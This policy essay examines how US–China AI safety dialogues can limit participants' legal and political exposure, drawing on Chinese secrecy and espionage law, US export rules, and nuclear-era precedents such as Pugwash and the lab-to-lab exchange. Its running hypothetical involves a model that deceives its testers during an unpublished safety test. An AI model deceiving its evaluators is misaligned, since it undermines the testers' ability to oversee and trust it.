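# Designing US–China AI safety dialogues to reduce participants' legal and political risk

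## Participants' legal and political risks, and the terms used for unofficial talks

In US–China AI safety dialogues, American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of advanced AI and what companies and governments might do about them. Most participants are scientists, policy scholars, former officials or people from AI companies. Some meetings are entirely private, while serving officials sit in on others, and the two governments have also held talks with each other. Both countries are among the leaders in building powerful AI systems, but relations between them are so strained that their experts would otherwise have few chances to discuss safety.

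Laws in both countries restrict what participants may tell each other, and domestic politics can make attending look suspect. Organizers have responded by running meetings in ways that lower the risk to participants but usually make discussion somewhat less candid. Outsiders can read the laws, but they rely mostly on organizers' accounts of what happens in the meetings.

Suppose an American at a workshop in Beijing asks a researcher from a Chinese AI laboratory whether the laboratory's newest model tried to deceive its testers during an unpublished safety test. This is an ordinary question among scientists, and the answer might help the American's laboratory look for the same fault.

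If the researcher answers, the employer could treat the result as a trade secret and take action over the leak. The secrecy authorities could decide it was a state secret. State security officers could treat the exchange as espionage, detain the researcher for up to 15 days without a criminal charge, and expel the American. An American who offered a technical detail in return might face questions at home from an export-control lawyer or a congressional committee. These outcomes are probably unlikely after one conversation, but the researcher cannot rule them out on the spot and loses almost nothing by declining to answer.

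### Chinese law

The broadest provision is Article 4 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), from the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The law has been in force since July 2023. Article 4 defines espionage to include stealing, "spying out", or illegally buying or providing state secrets, intelligence, or any other documents, data or items "related to national security or interests". The clause applies to foreigners with no link to any spy agency and to Chinese people who collude with them.

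In the workshop, the American would be the foreigner who "spied out" data, and the researcher would be the Chinese citizen who illegally provided it. Whether this fits depends on words that the legislators left undefined, above all "related to national security". The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), the Chinese text that courts apply, has "national security *and* interests" where the official English has "or". That may narrow the clause a little, but hardly enough to help someone decide whether to answer a question. The word "illegally" probably matters more, because providing data is presumably illegal only if some other rule forbids it. Much therefore depends on secrecy law and the employer's restrictions.

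The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that the revision of China's Counter-Espionage Law had widened espionage from state secrets and intelligence to almost anything, and that this could create legal risks for academics and researchers. The center's job is to warn about such risks, and the change was smaller than its warning suggests, because China's Supreme People's Court had already defined "intelligence" broadly in 2001. For the crime of passing secrets or intelligence abroad, the court's definition included matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public. An unpublished safety test meets the second condition. The crime, under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, normally carries five to ten years in prison.

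The NPC Standing Committee gave state security organs the power to punish conduct that falls short of a crime. They may warn a person or detain them for up to 15 days, with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000). An institution, which could include a dialogue's Chinese host, risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan if it knowingly gives a spy premises or other help. The Ministry of State Security may order a foreigner to leave the country and decide how long they are barred from returning. Deportation brings a ten-year ban, and the ministry's decision is final.

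State secrets are a narrower and, on paper, clearer category. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that an authority has identified by legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. Science and technology is one of the fields it lists. The lawyer Ross notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the revision kept the older definition. The Ministry of Science and Technology and National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *科学技术保密规定* (2015), a set of rules on scientific secrecy, applies the same test to research projects and their results. Under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), officials designate secrets from lists that specify each item's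 name, secrecy level, duration and permitted audience, and they must keep designations minimal and precise.

A test result becomes a state secret only if someone designates it as one, however sensitive it is, and the researcher may have difficulty finding out whether anyone has. The law's full Chinese text, available in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), requires officials to publish the lists only "within the relevant scope" (Article 15), which need not include the researcher, let alone the American. Secret documents must carry a mark, but a spoken answer has none. When investigators suspect a leak, the national or provincial secrecy office assesses whether the matter was secret (Article 53). In the workshop case, that assessment would come after the conversation.

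Article 29 also forbids bringing state secrets into private contacts and communications, so participants are no safer talking during a coffee break than in a formal session. Article 47 requires any citizen who discovers that a state secret has leaked, or may leak, to take remedial steps and report it promptly. Chinese participants may therefore be legally required to act on and report a leak even if everyone at the dialogue has promised confidentiality.

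The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets". Article 64 covers matters that "organs and units" produce or obtain in carrying out their functions and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The October 2023 draft set a higher threshold, requiring that the leak obstruct an institution's normal functions or harm national security or the public interest. The legislators left the details to separate rules.

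The scope of "work secrets" is debatable. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* interprets the law's article on work secrets as aimed mainly at government bodies and related entities, and traces the idea to the Civil Servant Law of 2005. The statute's definitions support much of that interpretation, since "organs and units" means state organs and institutions that handle state secrets. A private start-up that handles no state secrets would therefore fall outside the article, but a state-backed laboratory might be covered. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for instance, is a quasi-governmental developer of advanced models with central and municipal funding, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

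An undated Chinese rule posted by Southwest Jiaotong University, *对外科技交流保密提醒制度* (a "secrecy reminder system" for scientific exchange with foreigners), covers conferences, lectures and consulting, in China or abroad. It applies to institutions whose exchanges touch on secret scientific matters. Before an exchange inside China, their staff in secret-related posts must report to the employer and fill in a register; the employer reminds them of the secrecy code and keeps a record. Before an exchange abroad, they sign a secrecy pledge. The rule does not require them to get permission for exchanges inside China, but the State Secrets Law requires the same staff to get permission for foreign travel, as it already did in 2010.

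Employers have reasons to be stricter than that. The Counter-Espionage Law makes every enterprise and public institution responsible for precautions against espionage among its own staff, and state security officers can summon or reprimand managers who neglect them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Mok (2026), in *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets*, reports that rules in force since June 2026 extend trade-secret protection to data and algorithms. Official campaigns also encourage caution. For National Security Education Day in April 2026, Ren Kai (2026), in *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日*, argued that secrecy has no "outsiders" and concerns even people without access to secrets. A cautious manager might well decline a workshop invitation even when no law forbids attending.

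### American law and politics

American law punishes less of what a participant might say than Chinese law does, and its nearest equivalent to the Chinese rules is export control. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and a spoken explanation can qualify. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. A description of how a model behaved in a test often contains nothing the rules control. The legal risk grows as participants move from describing test results to explaining how to build or modify the system.

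The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to correspond with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have brought two indictments under it, in 1803 and 1852, and have never won a conviction. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, but it exempts genuine academic and scientific activity. An American who discusses model testing with Chinese scientists is very unlikely to violate either statute, but one who comes home and lobbies for a proposal at the request of a Chinese state body is more likely to have to register under the 1938 act.

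For most American participants, the more realistic risk is political. A House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023, has pressed universities over joint institutes in China, and Georgia Tech announced its withdrawal from one in 2024. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as improperly engaging with an adversary, which can hurt their careers and credibility. They also warn that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorized attempt to make foreign policy. They present this as a risk for organizers to plan for and do not report that it has happened.

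Chinese participants who travel to the United States also risk being refused entry at the border. According to an essay in the online magazine ChinaFile, researchers have found American officers increasingly questioning and turning back Chinese doctoral and postdoctoral students at airports, possibly under a 2020 presidential proclamation against people connected to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Those turned back have few legal ways to contest the decision.

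### What has led to prosecutions, and what people fear

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have prosecuted anyone for something said at an AI safety dialogue. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that there have been none in the United States, where criminal trials are mostly open. It is weaker evidence for China, where courts hear state-secrets cases in closed session.

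Scientists have gone to prison in the United States for sharing controlled research with foreign nationals. A federal jury convicted the plasma physicist J. Reece Roth of the University of Tennessee in 2008, partly for giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. The project was military research, which was subject to stricter export rules than those covering most AI work.

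The better-known cases come from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and ended in 2022 after 77 cases. According to ChinaFile, it drifted toward scientists of Chinese origin who had broken grant-disclosure rules. Prosecutors convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. Their cases failed against Gang Chen, a physicist at MIT, and Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas who borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from family and fellow churchgoers to pay for his defense. These prosecutions mostly concerned what scientists had told American institutions about their Chinese ties, and much less what they had told Chinese colleagues. The practical lesson for dialogue participants is to disclose the trip, the funding and the host.

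Chinese authorities do enforce the espionage and secrecy laws. Ross recalls the raids and detentions at consulting firms in 2023. The closest Chinese parallel to the workshop is a case the Ministry of State Security publicized in May 2025, though it is weaker evidence. The ministry said a university scholar surnamed Li had sent sensitive data abroad to publish in a foreign journal. The news aggregator GMT8 Press relayed the story in *University scholars smuggled sensitive classified data for publication in journals!* (2025). The ministry publishes such accounts as warnings, and Li's punishment, if any, is unclear.

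Fear can change behavior even without a prosecution, and a large study has examined this in the United States. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) followed 45,177 US-based researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics who were ethnically Chinese, as inferred from their names. They compared this group with 228,139 other US-based researchers, matched on earlier output, collaborations, career age and type of institution, to see whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2016, when relations between the countries began to deteriorate sharply.

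Through 2019, the ethnically Chinese researchers published about 8% less than expected based on the comparison group, and 11% less in US-based journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing.

The timing and spread of the decline point to fear as a cause. The decline began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. It was about as large among researchers with no Chinese co-authors, grants, past addresses or citations of research from China (8.7%) as among those with such ties (8.2%). Among researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of them probably born in America, it was about 5.5%. If enforcement were the only cause, we would expect the largest decline among researchers with ties to investigate. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility drove much of the change, but allow that a shortage of Chinese graduate students may have added to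 it. Publication records cannot show motive, and a scientist who left a university for a company that publishes little would look the same as one who had withdrawn out of fear. The data also stop in 2019 and cover all of science and engineering, not AI dialogues specifically. Still, they are a reason to take participants' nervousness seriously even though prosecutions are rare.

Some of those researchers fear both governments. One established scientist in an American laboratory told ChinaFile's essayist that they had stopped going back to China: "I don't want trouble from either side."

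### Tracks, confidentiality rules and the five practices

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and whom they speak for. Track 1 talks are between officials who represent their governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and are between private citizens, often former officials and scholars, who speak for themselves. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials join in a private capacity.

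Guest and colleagues note that people in Track II talks may have close contacts in government even though they are understood to speak personally. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say and affects how others interpret it. For example, an American who hears a Chinese professor endorse a test standard has to guess whether this is the professor's own opinion or something a ministry would accept.

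Confidentiality rules are separate from tracks. The best known is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use what they heard, but they may not reveal who said it, that person's affiliation or who else attended. "Off the record" is stricter, because participants agree not to report what was said at all. Suppose the Chinese researcher did answer the question about deception. Under the Chatham House Rule, the American could write that a workshop participant had described a model deceiving its testers, but could not do so if the conversation were off the record. Some organizers use "off the record" loosely to mean little more than the Chatham House Rule, so a careful participant asks which is meant before speaking. Both are promises among participants and have no force against a subpoena or a state security summons. Under either, organizers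 or governments can still issue a readout, a short public account of the meeting, if the participants agree to one.

Organizers of US–China dialogues rely on five practices, alone or in combination:

- Non-attribution, usually through the Chatham House Rule, separates remarks from names, which makes it harder for an employer, a security service or a politician to punish the speaker.
- Public-source discussion keeps the talk to lawfully published material, to lower the risk of leaking secrets, of breaching export rules and of capability disclosure, which means revealing how advanced a country's or company's AI systems are against its wishes.
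- Agreed statements of principle, also called consensus statements, give participants a shared text to publish, so that no one has to defend a personal remark or a technical detail in public.
- Third-country venues, in neither the United States nor China, spare both sides a trip into the other's jurisdiction, with its border questioning and possible exit bans.
- Sanctioned participation, which a participant's government has approved, requested or been told of in advance, lowers the risk that officials will later call the meeting unauthorized contact with a rival.

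## Nuclear precedents: Pugwash and the US–China weapons laboratory exchange

Scientists used most of these practices in nuclear diplomacy decades before anyone applied them to AI, and two of the nuclear exchanges are old enough to judge by their results. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, relied on private money and closed discussion among scientists who spoke for themselves, while the 1990s exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories relied on government approval and a short list of permitted topics. American politicians attacked both, and the laboratory exchange collapsed.

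### Pugwash

Western and Soviet scientists had almost no contact under Stalin. According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, preparations for a joint conference began soon after Stalin died in March 1953, because Western scientists thought they could not prevent a nuclear catastrophe without Soviet colleagues. The Western scientists also had reason to keep some distance from their own governments. Several vice presidents of Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association were close to the establishment, and after Britain decided to build a bomb, they in effect vetoed any antinuclear statement. The association lost its influence on policy and dissolved in 1959.

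The physicist Joseph Rotblat and the other organizers of the first Pugwash conference needed money. The American industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay if they met in his birthplace, the small town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, according to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, including four from the Soviet Union. They attended as individuals, and the organizers kept the press out of the discussions. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Dyson (1962) described the ninth conference as small, informal and devoted to one subject, like the earlier ones.

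In that private setting, scientists could try out ideas that neither government had adopted. At the tenth conference, in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests without relying entirely on foreign inspectors. Only three months later, in December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering to allow three such stations on Soviet soil. The two governments never agreed on inspections, and their 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

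Eaton's money caused trouble almost at once. Eaton liked to publicize the conferences and his friendship with Khrushchev in the American press, and American participants feared for their reputations. In 1960 three of them felt they had to write to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the scientists' relationship with Eaton. The following year, staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis that treated the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. The organizers eased Eaton out and then spent years close to insolvency. Private funding had kept the conferences independent of governments, but relying so heavily on one conspicuous donor linked everyone who attended to his politics.

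Governments could also disrupt meetings by controlling who entered their countries. NATO countries did not recognize East German passports, and after East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Western allies often refused to issue the special travel papers that its scientists needed instead. A meeting in a NATO country could therefore lose part of the Eastern delegation, whatever was on the agenda.

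Official American interest in Pugwash peaked around 1960, when two of Kennedy's future advisers, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, attended its conference in Moscow. Lyndon Johnson's administration was less interested, probably because the Vietnam War came to dominate East–West meetings and made it awkward for officials to sit through attacks on the president's policy. The administration was still willing to use the network when convenient. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, passed messages to North Vietnam through two Frenchmen, one of whom he knew from Pugwash. Neither Frenchman was an official, so Washington could have disowned the contact if it had become public.

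The Soviet participants had much less freedom than the Americans to distance themselves from their government. Guest and colleagues note that they had closer ties to the state. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the delegation, and the authorities controlled foreign travel, so a scientist who strayed far from the official position might not travel again. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans argued that defenses against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, and the Soviet participants defended their government's support for such systems. The ties that made the Soviet scientists less candid at the conferences also let them take the American argument to influential people at home, which probably made them more useful there. The Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972, and some historians give the conferences part of the credit.

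### How the laboratory exchange worked

The scientists in the laboratory exchange could hardly claim independence from government, since many of them designed nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the first contacts to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose links to China's weapons program were then little known. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 with a delegation of Chinese scientists and later arranged for Americans to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

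The US Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, authorized the contacts of the 1980s mainly to learn about China's weapons program, which Americans knew little about. Both sides understood this purpose. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had ties to intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

In 1994 Hecker proposed a regular program. Yang advised him to act either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". As a scientist, Hecker could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads, but as an official he would have to go through the military commission that oversaw it. CAEP's director could approve foreign visits without permission from above unless foreign officials were involved.

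The American side was more bureaucratic. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control and nonproliferation. The directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia made a proposal to CAEP in January 1995, which it accepted. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, calls the exchange unofficial but adds that it "derives its authority from close oversight of government officials on each side". Prindle managed Sandia's China programs and had good reason to present them well, but the article appeared before the scandal, so its description of the oversight was not a response to accusations.

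CAEP's scientists had suggested eight areas of cooperation, including laser fusion, shock-wave physics and computational physics. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, to build trust, and also to discuss the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department insisted on something narrower. A group of officials from the White House, the State, Energy and Defense Departments and the arms control agency approved each topic in advance. They allowed four at first:

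- protecting and accounting for nuclear materials
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation
- technologies for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
- technical questions about monitoring a ban on nuclear tests

They later added export controls, and the list then stayed the same until the exchange ended.

*The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), describes the other precautions. Counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors' backgrounds, briefed American scientists before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Delegations to China traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if some members knew Chinese. The US embassy in Beijing approved each visit. Each country paid its own expenses. At its peak, the program occupied the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American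 laboratory.

Chinese institutes also limited what they would share. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines, to help experts tell mining explosions from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because even data from mines might help outsiders work out how powerful its past tests had been.

The scientists got a fair amount done within these limits. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to Beijing for a 1997 workshop on how American laboratories help enforce export controls. The US embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material, with sensors, alarms and accounting software, at a civilian institute near Beijing. They also published a bilingual primer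 on the subject.

Hecker says, however, that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists because the narrow agenda kept it from following up on the basic science that interested them most. CAEP employed about 20,000 people, and its former director, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of them worked on nuclear materials security and related subjects.

### The Cox Report and its critics

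In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the classified report of January 1999, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*. A declassified version followed in May.

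The Cox committee's main charge was that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including every one then deployed on a US ballistic missile (*Cox Report Overview*, Arms Control Today). The committee listed "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods. In a passage on the exchange, quoted in *The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua, 1999), it accused senior CAEP staff of visiting American laboratories to "collect intelligence". It also warned that such visits let them approach American scientists outside the official meetings.

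The Select Committee described one case from a laboratory exchange in which Chinese scientists pressed an American lecturing in China to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. The American knew that the answer was classified and offered an analogy instead, then immediately saw that the audience had understood the hint. The committee gave no name, date or technical detail, so outsiders cannot check the story, but it is plausible because an expert who wants to be helpful may well offer an analogy after refusing to answer a question.

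The committee also described the case of Peter Lee, a physicist who admitted answering questions and drawing diagrams about classified laser-fusion research during a 1985 lecture in China. Lee pleaded guilty in 1997 and received a year in a halfway house, a fine and community service.

Scientists attacked the report within months. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the exchange had helped China's weapons program. They complained that the committee had ignored the exchange's controls and had not distinguished open research in high-energy physics from contacts between weapons scientists. They also doubted that China, which had stopped nuclear testing in 1996, could field a new warhead from stolen information without testing it. Panofsky argued in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the proposed restrictions would damage American security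 more than the alleged spying. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, admitted in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that haste had left the report with statements that "will not stand scrutiny".

The critics were mostly right about the exchange, but they had a stake in it. Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford chapter on it, was responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group. Panofsky went too far in writing that the committee had presented no evidence of classified losses through visits or exchanges, because the story of the analogy, if true, describes such a loss. The alleged incident may date from the looser contacts of the 1980s, as Lee's lecture did. In Hecker's account, an intelligence review under Admiral David Jeremiah took a middle position. The reviewers concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information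 through espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. They also urged the government to assess both the value and the risks of scientific contacts.

Although Hecker defends the exchange, he now thinks that Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and organized research, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself on similar lines. A list of approved topics could keep warhead designs out of the discussion but could hardly stop visitors from seeing how a well-run laboratory operates.

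### What happened to the participants

Official approval and a narrow agenda gave participants some legal protection. Neither the case against Peter Lee nor the one against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, concerned anything said in the approved sessions of the 1990s. Approval records also let the program's defenders show which officials had authorized each topic.

They did much less to protect participants from suspicion. The planners had recognized the program's risks from the start, including accusations of espionage and "real or perceived" mishaps that could end careers. In 1995, as the exchange was getting under way, Energy Department investigators began looking for the source of a suspected leak about the W-88, an advanced submarine-launched warhead. According to the Select Committee, they compared a list of people who had worked on the warhead with a list of those who had traveled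 to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. Even approved contact was enough to put someone on the second list.

Wen Ho Lee became the main suspect. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and prosecutors later had him held in solitary confinement. They never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, so Lee is a poor example of an innocent participant, but the method used to search for suspects would have implicated innocent people too.

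Chinese institutions pulled back first. In February 1999, three months before the declassified report came out, they postponed work on verifying the test ban and a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's senior arms control diplomat, canceled plans to attend a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would only inflame passions. Beijing then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

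The report also hurt the Chinese participants personally. Hu Side told Hecker that it had been very damaging to Hu himself and to General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw nuclear weapons research. Many Chinese people believed the charge of theft, and some of the country's weapons pioneers found that even friends and family doubted their achievements. Outsiders cannot verify this private account, but it fits what Qian did in 2003. When American officials tried to revive the exchange that year, he asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial".

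That refusal is the clearest evidence of what official approval is worth. One administration had requested the exchange and approved every topic, and the next would not say in writing that it had done any good. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing a restart with "less sensitive activities". Hecker wrote in 2026 that the exchange had never recovered.

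Less official channels did better. CAEP kept meeting American academics and the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences while refusing to deal with the laboratories. After moving to Stanford in 2005, Hecker took up many of the same subjects with many of the same people in foundation-funded university seminars. By his account, these came closer to the original idea of the exchange than the official program had. It probably helped that university seminars were a less tempting political target than foreign visitors to a weapons laboratory. Chinese participants still depended on their government, which severely restricted their foreign travel after 2013, so most of the seminars had to take place in China.

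### A shared glossary

The channel between the American academy and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control also led to an unusually safe joint product, an English–Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms published in 2008. The laboratories had started a similar project by 1998, when, according to Prindle, CAEP scientists were reviewing a US–China glossary on protecting and accounting for nuclear materials.

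Experts can compile a glossary at little risk because they can work from treaties, textbooks and other published material. They don't have to describe a warhead or defend a government's policy, and a suspicious official can read the whole glossary. It is still useful, because experts can disagree for years without noticing that they mean different things by the same word. The usual Chinese term for "deterrence", *weishe*, also suggests coercion, so a Chinese listener may hear a threat when an American means to describe a defensive policy.

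Participants give up any discussion of what either side can do. A definition of "warhead", for example, does not cover how many warheads a country has or how safe they are. Later organizers of AI talks still borrowed the idea.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the 1990s the two governments controlled nearly all the sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department could decide what its laboratories discussed, and American scientists knew from the classification rules roughly what they could not say. Most of the sensitive knowledge about advanced AI is held by companies, and much of it is commercially secret rather than classified. A government's support for a meeting does not release researchers from a duty of confidentiality to their employer, so company researchers also need the employer's permission, which may be harder to get. They may also worry more about revealing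 information to American competitors at the meeting than to Chinese academics.

Safety is also harder to separate from capability in AI. Los Alamos could demonstrate locks, sensors and accounting software without discussing warhead design. An AI safety test often reveals what a model can do, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Officials who approved "nuclear materials accounting" as a topic had settled most of what participants could say, whereas approving "AI safety" would leave most of those decisions to the participants.

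## Two guides for organizers: what to keep confidential and what to leave off the agenda

Organizers of AI dialogues have to set most of the agenda themselves and decide how much to tell outsiders about the meeting. Two guides from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offer advice. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest and colleagues, October 2023) is mostly about how to run a meeting. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written six months later, covers what participants could discuss without leaking sensitive information. All four authors think such dialogues are promising, but neither guide tests its advice against an actual dialogue.

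### Where the 2023 advice comes from

Almost nobody had written about AI safety dialogues by 2023, so Guest and colleagues based their advice on past meetings that resembled one, two handbooks by experienced organizers of Track II talks (Burgess and Burgess; Jones), and their own knowledge of AI governance. They chose three examples of such meetings: Pugwash; the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms; and a series of workshops on AI ethics that has brought together Eastern and Western participants since 2019.

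They acknowledge the weaknesses. By their count, only 12 of Asilomar's 139 participants came from countries not allied with the United States, so it offers little evidence of how rivals talk to each other. The handbooks are mainly about resolving violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country. The authors had "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular", and they tell organizers to ignore any recommendation whose reasoning does not apply.

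The guide's choice of cases has a more serious gap. It relies most on Pugwash, in which Chinese scientists took little part. It borrows the idea of a shared glossary from US–China cooperation on nuclear security but leaves the nuclear security talks themselves for others to study. Those talks are the closer precedent for a meeting that people may later call a cover for spying. The guide's advice is therefore much better on how to get people talking than on what to do if a government turns against a meeting it once approved.

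### Speakers, attendance and readouts

Guest and colleagues are most confident about hiding who said what. They expect people to speak more freely if nobody can quote them by name. They also think anonymity can protect a proposal. If a Chinese scientist suggests that laboratories warn each other about dangerous faults, an American politician may dismiss the idea as Chinese. The idea has a better chance of a fair hearing if nobody knows who proposed it.

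Guest and colleagues admit that confidentiality may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways". They don't spell out how, but a company researcher could, for example, assure the room that the company tests every model for dangerous abilities, and nobody could later hold the company to that in public. They accept this drawback for unofficial meetings of scientists but think confidentiality might do more harm than good in talks between governments.

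Asilomar's main organizer, Paul Berg, instead invited journalists. He thought their presence kept people from seeing the conference as "a secretive meeting of scientists" who imposed their conclusions on everyone else. Guest and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest copying it only where public legitimacy is especially important. Berg's concern about secrecy probably deserves more weight than that in the US–China case, because suspicious politicians can imagine the worst about a closed meeting. But Chinese laboratory researchers seem unlikely to say anything informative in front of reporters.

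They are less sure about hiding who attended, and suggest naming only the people who would benefit and saying that the list is incomplete. A confidential list lowers the political risk of coming and prevents one controversial guest from discrediting everyone else. But it also deprives participants of credit for working on safety, which may be part of why they came and may help them persuade others afterwards. A partial list seems sensible, though it invites people to guess who is missing.

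They also advise organizers to invite people with a range of views about the other country, including hawks, so that critics can't easily call the meeting naive. As they acknowledge, this does less good if the list is confidential and the public never learns that the hawks were there.

Finally, they suggest that organizers consider publishing a readout. A readout can show that experts in both countries worry about the same dangers, which weakens the argument that safety measures are pointless because the other side will never adopt them. It can also recommend specific steps, as Asilomar's summary statement did, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from that statement. But a readout from unnamed experts is easy to ignore, so organizers who promise anonymity may have to settle for describing the kinds of people who attended.

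### What the Chatham House Rule protects

Chatham House's wording of the Rule protects the identity of everyone present, whereas Guest and colleagues describe a norm that conceals only the speaker's identity and treat attendance as a separate choice. An organizer who simply announces the Chatham House Rule has therefore promised to keep attendance confidential, and should get participants' consent before publishing even a partial list. The Rule can also cover only part of a meeting, so an organizer could apply it to a technical session and leave the opening speeches on the record.

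The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they heard without naming the speaker, which gives little protection when only a few people could have made the remark. Suppose an American reports that "a participant" described a model deceiving its testers after a certain kind of training. If only three Chinese companies train models that way, and only one of them sent somebody to Beijing that week, specialists will guess the source. The Rule therefore protects general opinions about regulation much better than the specific technical remarks that other researchers would most like to hear. Putting the session off the record would prevent such guesses, but participants then couldn't pass on the warning about the model.

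In a footnote, Guest and colleagues write that they think hiding participants' identities from governments is neither possible nor desirable. They don't explain why, but visa applications and border records give officials the names of foreign visitors, and some Chinese researchers must report contacts with foreigners or get permission to travel. A meeting that organizers had tried to hide would also look far worse, if discovered, than one officials had always known about.

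Once officials know who attended, they can ask what was said. If the researcher at the Beijing workshop answered the question about deception, the Rule would keep the researcher's name out of the newspapers, but it would not stop state security officers from summoning every Chinese participant separately. A colleague who feared that the answer was a state secret might feel legally bound to report it before being summoned, and one participant's disclosure would be enough to break the promise of confidentiality.

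An American participant could face questions from the FBI or a congressional committee, but can usually decline a voluntary interview, hire a lawyer and contest a subpoena in court. The main danger for most Americans is political attack, which depends on publicity. The Rule therefore probably protects American participants much better than Chinese ones.

Confidentiality still helps the Chinese participants, because officials can tolerate a contact in private that they would have to disown if it became a scandal. Guest and colleagues point out that public anger at someone who attended can make a government less willing to deal with that person, even if officials knew about the visit from the start. Their example comes from the United States, where Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash partly because it feared being accused of consorting with communist stooges.

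Participants whose own government questions them are best protected if they have said nothing it could object to, and that depends on the agenda.

### A filter for topics

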